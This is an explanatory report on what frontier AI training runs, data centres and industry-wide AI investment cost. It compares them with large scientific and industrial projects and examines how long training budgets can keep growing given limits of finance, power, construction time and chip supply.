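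## What a frontier AI training run costs, and how it compares with the largest projects

When people quote the cost of an AI model, they may mean the final training run, the research behind it, the data centre that ran it or the whole industry's investment. Epoch AI estimated the first three figures in the table, and the economist Jason Furman estimated the last in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

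| What the figure covers | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Grok 4, 2025 | $0.5 billion |
| One company's research computing for a year | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion |
| One data centre | Colossus 2, mid-2026 | $36 billion |
| A year of investment by the whole industry | United States, late 2026 | $840 billion |

The last figure is almost 1,700 times the first, so AI can look cheaper than a telescope or more expensive than the Apollo programme, depending on which figure a writer picks.

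### Pricing a single run

The standard estimates of training cost come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They priced 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. A developer can reuse its chips after a run, so they charged each run only for the value that the equipment lost in the meantime, plus electricity:

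amortised cost ≈ value of equipment at the start × depreciation rate × length of run + energy

Cottier and colleagues assumed that equipment loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, a continuous rate of 0.32. If a developer trains a model for three months on new equipment that cost $1 billion, the run costs $1 billion × 0.32 × 0.25, or $80 million, before energy. If the equipment is a year old, it is worth $724 million and the same run costs $58 million before energy.

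By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the equipment cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether a model can pay for itself, and the higher one for estimating how much money a newcomer needs. Google's Gemini Ultra used more computing than GPT-4 but cost $30 million, partly because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and avoids another company's markup. Another reason is that the method treated those chips as having lost more than half their value before training began.

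Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from GPT-4, they calculated that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI's November 2026 figure is much higher, at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs rise 43-fold over three years, compared with 14-fold at the lower rate.

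| Estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Amortised cost, 45 models | 2.4-fold (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1) |
| Amortised cost, without models trained on TPUs | 2.9-fold |
| Cost at cloud rental prices | 2.6-fold |
| Purchase cost of the equipment | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5-fold |

The first four estimates come from Cottier and colleagues. They had to guess what TPUs cost to make, because Google does not sell them, and leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate considerably. The sample also includes systems for playing games and recognising images, and ends in 2023.

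Epoch AI does not explain how it calculated the 3.5-fold rate, but the rate is close to what its other figures imply. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar spent on chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.49 gives yearly cost growth of about 3.4-fold.

The costs of individual runs suggest a somewhat lower rate. Epoch AI lists OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, at $4 million in December 2019, GPT-3 at $2 million in May 2020 and Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025, all in 2023 dollars. Costs grew 2.4-fold a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, but 2.9-fold a year if GPT-3 is the starting point. The starting point matters so much because the record cost rises in jumps. It rose only from $4 million to $5 million between late 2019 and late 2022, then reached $40 million with GPT-4 four months later. The list has gaps, especially among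 recent models, so 3.5-fold growth could still be right, but a forecaster should probably allow for anything from 2.4 to 3.5.

### How much of the growth came from money

At Epoch AI's rates, larger budgets account for 78% of the growth in training compute (log 3.5 ÷ log 5). As a check, chips improve 1.49-fold a year, which explains 25% of fivefold growth and leaves 75% for spending. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in compute is 4- to 6-fold, which gives spending a share of 71 to 78%.

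If costs grew only 2.9-fold a year, spending's share would fall to 66%, and each dollar would have to buy 1.7 times as much computing as the year before. Chips have improved more slowly than that by Epoch's measure, though developers may have made up the difference by keeping their chips busier or using less precise arithmetic.

Either way, bigger budgets clearly drive much of the growth in AI training compute, though a smaller share than in the step from the Tevatron to the Large Hadron Collider, where spending explained roughly all of the increase in energy. The table shows how the compute in record runs would grow if budgets rose more slowly and chips kept improving at the same rate.

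| Budget for the record run | Doubling time of compute | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to grow 3.5-fold a year | 5 months | 125-fold |
| Grows 3% a year, like the economy | 1.6 years | 3.6-fold |
| Stays the same | 1.7 years | 3.3-fold |

A frozen budget would therefore slow the growth of compute drastically by AI's standards. But compute would still double slightly faster than the equivalent energy of accelerators did over their best six decades, and much faster than telescope aperture ever has.

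The average improvement of 1.49-fold is misleading for short periods. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Rapid spending can also raise prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that the data centre boom has pushed up the price of memory chips. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic made $5 billion of short-term computing commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Slower budget growth might ease such pressures, in which case the last two rows of the table are slightly pessimistic. But chip companies fund research from their sales, so a long budget freeze could also slow chip improvement.

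### The research behind a run

Developers run many experiments before the final run and pay the people who design them. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Computing equipment made up 47 to 65% of the total, research staff 29 to 49% and energy only 2 to 6%. Much of the staff cost was company stock, and excluding it lowers the staff percentage to between 22 and 33%.

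To include experiments and failed attempts, they assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. More recent evidence suggests a higher multiple. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute each model used and the rental price of chips. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the documents each company published before listing its shares.

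| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Even the lowest multiple exceeds the range Cottier and colleagues assumed. The measures differ somewhat, because a company's total includes basic research and models it never releases. MiniMax's share is also very uncertain, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, someone who knows only the price of the final run could easily underestimate a frontier company's research computing tenfold.

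Developing an airliner is a good comparison for this spending, because the developer pays for the design once and then tries to recover the money from many customers. Airbus spent about $3 billion a year developing the A380, or perhaps $4.5 billion in today's money. OpenAI spent about the same on research computing in 2024, not counting staff. But Airbus intended to sell the A380 for decades, whereas OpenAI has replaced its leading models every year or so.

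### The costliest runs of 2025 and 2026

The training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the largest with a published estimate. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost an estimated $500 million. That is well above the trend found by Cottier and colleagues, in which costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's cost, a record run in July 2025 would have cost about $305 million.

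Denain and Wu's method gives a rough check on the $500 million:

rental cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip like Nvidia's H100, a common choice for training in 2024 and 2025, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the run needs about 470 million chip-hours, which would cost about $940 million to rent at $2 an hour. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high as amortised costs, so the two estimates agree well. But they thought their figures for individual runs could be wrong by a factor of three or four. If the same is true here, Grok 4 could have cost as little as $150 million or more than $1.5 billion.

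Epoch's list contains no costs for 2026 models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the same data to July 2026 and still shows a record cost only about ten times GPT-4's. That record can rise only when Epoch has enough information to estimate a newer model's cost, so the chart does not mean that costs have stopped rising.

Extending the trend from Grok 4, a record run in December 2026 would cost $1.7 billion at 2.4-fold annual growth and $2.9 billion at 3.5-fold. Company spending points to a similar figure. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is close to $40 billion a year, presumably including the cost of serving customers. If half went to research, and a tenth of that to final runs, as at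 OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year on all its final runs together. The most expensive run of 2026 therefore probably cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, which would mean the billion-dollar run arrived a little earlier than Cottier and colleagues forecast.

At those prices, training Grok 4 cost about a fifth of the $2.6 billion estimate for the Giant Magellan Telescope, and a run at the top of the 2026 range would cost slightly more than the telescope. The Future Circular Collider, at $19 billion, would cost at least six times as much as any of these runs. But the telescope should be useful for decades, while a $2 billion model may lead the field for only a few months. Spread over 30 years, the telescope's construction costs less than $90 million a year.

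### The largest data centres

The buildings and equipment used to train a model cost far more than the training run. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, when it had 946 MW of power for its computers.

The record for the largest AI data centre changes hands quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first in early November, at 1,037 MW. Epoch's data centre database now ranks Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW, with computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips.

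These costs are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives $39.3 billion for New Carlisle and $31.2 billion for OpenAI's 824 MW site in Abilene, Texas. Both figures, like the one for Colossus 2, come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch calculates costs largely from estimated power. At that rate, Colossus 2 has now cost about $47 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts a 200 MW campus at $8.2 billion. After subtracting the power used for cooling, that is about $49 million per megawatt, 30% more than Epoch's rate.

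By June 2026, Colossus 2 had cost about as much as the whole Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, but it took up a much smaller share of the economy. SpaceXAI began clearing the land in February 2025, so spending averaged about $28 billion a year, or just under 0.1% of American GDP. That is less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's peak share, and about the same as the Panama Canal's in its main construction years. The canal still earns tolls more than a century later, whereas about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that will probably be obsolete within several years.

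We can use Colossus 2 to check the estimate for 2026, although Epoch warns that not all of a data centre is used to train one model. If its computing equipment cost $24 billion, using all of it for three months would cost about $2 billion by the amortised method, plus electricity. A developer could spend more by training for longer or across several sites.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It is growing about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute is growing fivefold. For both rates to continue, developers would have to use a growing share of each site, train for longer or link more sites together. The largest planned site on Epoch's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 MW in 2028. At $38 million per megawatt, it would cost about $86 billion.

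### Investment by the whole industry

The five American companies that spend the most on data centres (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) made combined capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026. Estimates of investment as a share of national income vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

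| Measure | Period | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | 4% |
| Capital spending by the five companies | 2025 | about 1.3% |
| Capital spending by the five companies | 2026 (projected) | about 2.5% |
| Data centres, computers and communications equipment | Late 2026 | about 2.5% |
| The part of that spending above its 2015–2022 trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% |

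The first row is much too broad for AI, because it includes ordinary office computers and software. The five companies' spending includes projects abroad and Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out firms such as SpaceXAI. Furman's last two figures are probably the best available. The true share for AI should lie between them, since some of the 2.5% would have gone to ordinary computing anyway, and some of the spending in the old trend may have shifted to AI.

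The right precedents for this total are the railway and telecom booms. On the wider measure, AI investment has passed the American telecom peak of about 1.2% of GDP, and on the narrower one it roughly matches that peak. It is still well below the railway peaks of 6 to 7%.

Averaged over the whole boom, spending was 2.4% of GDP for American railways from 1865 to 1890 and 0.8% for telecoms from 1996 to 2003, according to an earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh. The September version projects an average of 3.6% for AI from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total, and concludes that this would be larger than any earlier American boom. But spending in 2025 and 2026 was well below that average. If it was 1.3% and 2.5% of GDP, it would have to average about 4.2% over the next six years to reach the projection. The March draft projected an average of only 2.8%, so the forecast rose by almost a third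 in six months and could fall as quickly.

Even the largest AI projects make up a small share of the industry's yearly investment. Colossus 2 accounts for about 3%, and a $2 billion training run for about 0.25%.

### The effect on GDP

Investment worth 2.5% of GDP adds less than 2.5% to GDP when much of the equipment is imported. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual boom with a scenario in which data centre spending had stayed on its old trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending was worth 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about one percentage point went on imported equipment, which adds to production abroad. The boom in AI shares also made households richer and more willing to spend, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

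Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. This seems hard to reconcile with the figure above, but it covered a broader category and counted investment without subtracting imports. Furman also cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere.

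Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction other than data centres, power and housing fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates caused by the boom may explain part of these declines, although Furman's figures don't separate their effect from that of other causes.

If AI investment fell back to its old trend and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to the model. That would be far from a recession. However, the model treats busts as nearly the reverse of booms, and Furman stresses that it is only one model.

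## How long AI training budgets can keep growing

Training costs have recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, and no budget can grow that fast for long. Forecasters have said this since 2018, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Their arithmetic was sound, but they used it to predict when growth would slow and what would happen next, and it was poor at both.

### Earlier forecasts

Carey calculated in 2018 how long compute could keep growing about tenfold a year. He set a limit of 1% of GDP for governments and $20 billion for companies, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent each year on research and development. At that rate, companies would reach their limit between early 2022 and early 2023. But GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost only about $40 million, one five-hundredth of that limit, because the trend had ended long before anyone ran out of money. *“AI and Compute”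 trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, written almost three years after OpenAI published the trend, argued that it had ended at about the time of publication. Epoch AI later measured a doubling time of six months, compared with the 3.4 months OpenAI had reported.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University, extended the same trend. On their projection, a record training run would cost $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would exceed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and American GDP by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, it would reach GDP only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and perhaps already had. They were right, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for 2020.

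They also expected developers to rely less on larger runs and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, but runs kept growing. Compared with GPT-3, GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute and Grok 4 about 1,600 times. Compute growth had slowed to roughly fourfold a year, a rate developers could afford for much longer.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined limits on power, chip manufacturing, data and networks, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, developers would reach that size in spring 2029. The run would cost about $50 billion if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year. Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for it, but suggested that a model like GPT-5 might persuade investors if it earned over $20 billion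 in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by the following February, so it has probably met that condition.

### Applying the ceiling formula to current costs

The most expensive run of 2026 probably cost about $2 billion, or 0.006% of a $32 trillion American economy. The table applies the time-to-ceiling formula to that figure, assuming the economy grows 4% a year. The ceilings are 0.1% of GDP ($32 billion), the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% ($128 billion) and Carey's 1% ($320 billion). The slowest growth rate in the table, 1.7-fold, is how fast the largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

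| Growth in cost per year | Years to 0.1% of GDP | Years to 0.4% | Years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 2.4-fold | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 1.7-fold | 5.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Slowing growth from 3.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year delays reaching the middle ceiling by five years, which is longer than the delay from raising the ceiling tenfold at any of these rates. An error in the starting cost matters less. If the most expensive run of 2026 cost $1 billion, every date in the top row moves back by seven months.

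These figures understate what a developer has to finance, because they count only the value that the equipment loses during the run. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, equipment loses about 8% of its value in a three-month run. A $128 billion run of that length would need $1.6 trillion of equipment, nearly twice what the American industry invests in a year. Over nine months, it would still need more than $500 billion of equipment. The industry's total investment is therefore likely to limit training budgets before they reach the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

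That total is already about 2.5% of GDP. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would match the British railway peak of 7% in about two years. The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

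After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $4 trillion in 2029, about 11% of American GDP. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Revenue and credit

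Developers have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), too much capacity erodes profit margins, and too little drives customers to competitors. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about twice its annualised revenue in February, so it depends heavily on investors.

So far, investors have been willing to fund this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion expansion announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion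 without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion of loans is paying for data centres at five sites, with Google backing the rent payments.

If the lease payments have to repay all $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, they come to about $8 billion a year. That was nearly equal to Anthropic's revenue when it announced the expansion. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the payments would be about a sixth of that. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on compute.

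That seems right for Anthropic, but its case is favourable. Lenders committed much of the money before the revenue arrived, and the bet paid off unusually quickly. The guarantees also protect lenders less than they might appear to, because Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt them along with the borrower. Companies without such guarantors may find it harder to borrow. The Information called capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies.

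Even the largest companies are beginning to need outside money. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026 if it stayed on course. They are making up the difference partly with bonds. The Bank of England warned in November that the scale of AI borrowing was making the financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. If this AI-related borrowing doubled every year and other borrowing stayed the same, the AI-related share would pass 40% in three years.

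The Bank of England puts these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion once it counts leases, guarantees and promised purchases as well as bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

Shareholders have become more cautious too. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Lower share prices make raising money by selling stock more expensive, which matters most to companies that spend more than they earn. The decline has not yet stopped any of the large projects described here, but railway and telecom investment both fell by about half within three years of their peaks.

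### Power and construction time

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electric power to limit training runs before anything else did. Its estimate for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP started from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 chips and about 27 MW. The larger run needs 5,000 times as much compute. By 2030, Epoch expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy per operation, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

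27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

That is about 4.5 times the power of Colossus 2, and a site that size would cost about $210 billion at Epoch's current rate of $38 million per megawatt. However, a developer could divide the run among several sites. Epoch estimated one company could assemble between 2,000 and 45,000 MW across the United States by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast utilities will expand or how much of the new supply one company could get.

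Time may be a tighter constraint than power. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so a developer that wants a larger one in late 2028 must commit the money now. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once, but a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the chips may require new factories that take four or five years to build. These delays add up if investors want to see what each step earns before paying for the next. Epoch estimated that they would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

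This argument is weaker now because Anthropic's lenders did not wait for results and its partners are building five sites in parallel. Epoch also noted that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

The sites now under construction suggest a mild slowdown at most. If Epoch AI's trend holds, the largest site will have the computing capacity of a little over 5 million H100 chips by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned for that date, would have the capacity of 3.7 million, about four months behind the trend.

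### Run length and chip supply

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but this has a natural limit. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early, or it can wait and use better chips and algorithms. If the run lasts L years and everything improves at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to:

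L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

By this formula, a training run that lasts a full year instead of nine months gives a result only 6% below the best. But once longer runs stop helping, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

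More chips will be hard to get at that pace. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If runs stop getting longer and compute still grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips must double every year. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If that total tripled in 2026, a run using all of Colossus 2 would use about 2.5% of the new total. Three doublings would bring the share to 20% in late 2029. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the best-supplied company could devote about a quarter of American AI capacity to one run. Fivefold growth therefore probably can't last far beyond 2030 unless chip production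 grows faster.

### Deliberate delays

Developers or governments may also slow training on purpose. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, along with investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy, among the most credible reasons current trends might break this decade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and make the model's behaviour safer.

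A single six-week delay shifts the curve later without changing its slope. If every developer added a six-week pause to each year of work, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 4.2-fold. A binding limit on the size of runs would have a much larger effect, but Anthropic's delay does not impose one.

### Where AI resembles the older machines

Like recent accelerators and telescopes, training runs have grown mainly because developers spend more on each one. The returns are also diminishing. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year while training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so each equal gain has required a much larger run than the last. Garfinkel compares this with drug discovery, where progress has been steady although research spending has grown exponentially.

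Equal steps on a capability index need not be worth equal amounts of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, while the index would rise by about six points in that time at its average rate. New products and extra capacity for serving customers contributed to that growth, but customers are clearly willing to pay much more for somewhat better models. Particle physicists had no such customers, so for each new accelerator they had to persuade a government that the next discoveries were worth the price.

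### Many chips instead of one large machine

A training cluster is more like a wind farm than a single turbine in two respects. It contains many identical chips, so the failure of one removes very little capacity, whereas a turbine with a cracked blade stops producing electricity. Chipmakers also gain experience from every unit they produce. Most of the costs that made large generators uneconomic should therefore not apply to a cluster.

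They still apply to the parts that have to work together. Lohn and Musser describe a 2021 language model, Megatron-Turing, that was too large for any single chip, so each copy was spread across 280 chips that constantly exchanged results. They thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could divide the work much further. Since then, Meta has trained one model on 16,000 chips, and single sites have grown far larger.

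Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Suppose a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then have a failure about every three hours, and a cluster of 1.5 million chips would have one every two minutes. If each failure stopped the run for five minutes, the larger cluster would make almost no progress. Developers therefore need software that lets the remaining chips continue, and spare chips to replace the failed ones.

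Communication delays set a more distant limit. A model learns from batches of data, one after another, and each batch must pass through all the model's layers in order. Larger models have more layers, so each batch takes longer. Developers can process more data per batch, but beyond a certain size this hardly speeds up learning. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would stop runs from growing beyond 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP with current network designs. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, developers would reach that range between late 2030 and early 2033. Better networks could raise the limit.

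### Algorithms, customers and automated research

A larger telescope mirror collects more light whatever else astronomers invent, but mirror size is only one input to what a telescope can detect. Compute is likewise only one input to a model's abilities, and better algorithms can achieve the same result with less of it. By 2018, matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took one twenty-fifth of the original compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For recent models, Epoch AI estimates a gain of threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold.

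Lohn and Musser object that these gains have already contributed to progress throughout the boom, so to make up for slower compute growth, researchers would have to find improvements faster than they do now. Researchers also test new algorithms by running experiments, and a smaller computing budget allows fewer experiments.

AI also differs from colliders, more obviously, in earning revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only three- to fourfold. AI companies therefore did not face the shortage of customers that ended the growth of tankers and the A380. But tankers and airliners earned revenue too, and tanker owners had more demand than they could meet until late 1973. Revenue raises the limit on spending only while customers keep paying, and chips that are serving customers are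 unavailable for training.

Unlike the older machines, AI could speed up its own development, by helping to design better algorithms and chips, or speed up the economy as a whole. Epoch AI notes that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace much of that labour might justify investing trillions of dollars.

Faster economic growth alone would not extend the current trend by much. If the economy grew 30% a year instead of 4%, a budget growing 3.5-fold a year would reach 0.4% of GDP in 4.2 years instead of 3.4. Faster progress in algorithms would matter more, because developers could improve their models without larger budgets. It would also make long training runs less worthwhile, since a model would fall behind sooner while it was still training.

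### Chip factories, where costs kept rising

Garfinkel mentions chipmaking as another field where progress has required ever more research. Chip factories are also the best precedent for budgets that rose for decades without a halt. A leading factory cost roughly $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s and about $20 billion in the early 2020s, so the cost doubled about every seven years. Chipmakers paid for this from sales, which rose about fourfold worldwide over the same period, to roughly $575 billion a year.

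The cost of a leading chip factory still grew faster than the industry's sales, rising from about 1% of yearly revenue to about 3.5%. Most manufacturers dropped out, and the number of companies making the most advanced processors fell from more than 20 in the early 2000s to three now. AI training could follow the same path, with larger budgets and fewer companies able to afford them.

The precedent of chip factories supports continued growth in AI training budgets, but at a much slower rate than today's. Factory costs rose about 10% a year, while AI training costs double in less than seven months. Anthropic's revenue has kept up with that pace so far, but chip sales never had to grow that fast to pay for new factories.

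### What slower budget growth would do

If budgets stopped growing, chips would still improve about 1.49-fold a year. Training compute would then grow a quarter as fast on a logarithmic scale, so an increase that now takes six years would take 24. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that, after a slowdown between 2027 and 2029, scaling that recently took six years would take 20 to 25.

The table adds an intermediate case in which budgets grow 1.7-fold a year. Its last column multiplies the growth in compute by algorithmic progress, assumed to continue at threefold a year.

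| Budget growth per year | Compute growth per year | Time to repeat six years of compute growth | Time including algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (current) | 5-fold | 6 years | 6 years |
| 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 years | 8 years |
| None | 1.49-fold | 24 years | 11 years |

Algorithmic progress therefore makes a large difference, provided it doesn't depend on growing budgets. If it slowed in proportion to compute, the last figure would also be 24 years. *Slowdown After 2028* gives two further reasons for pessimism: developers may run out of natural text at about the same time, and training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. Epoch thought in 2024 that AI-generated text could relieve the shortage, though the evidence was mixed.

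Epoch AI doesn't expect growth in training runs to stop suddenly even if spending levels off, because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to its old ones. The company can also use a larger share of its chips for training. Either would let the largest runs grow faster than the bottom row of the table implies, at least for a few years.
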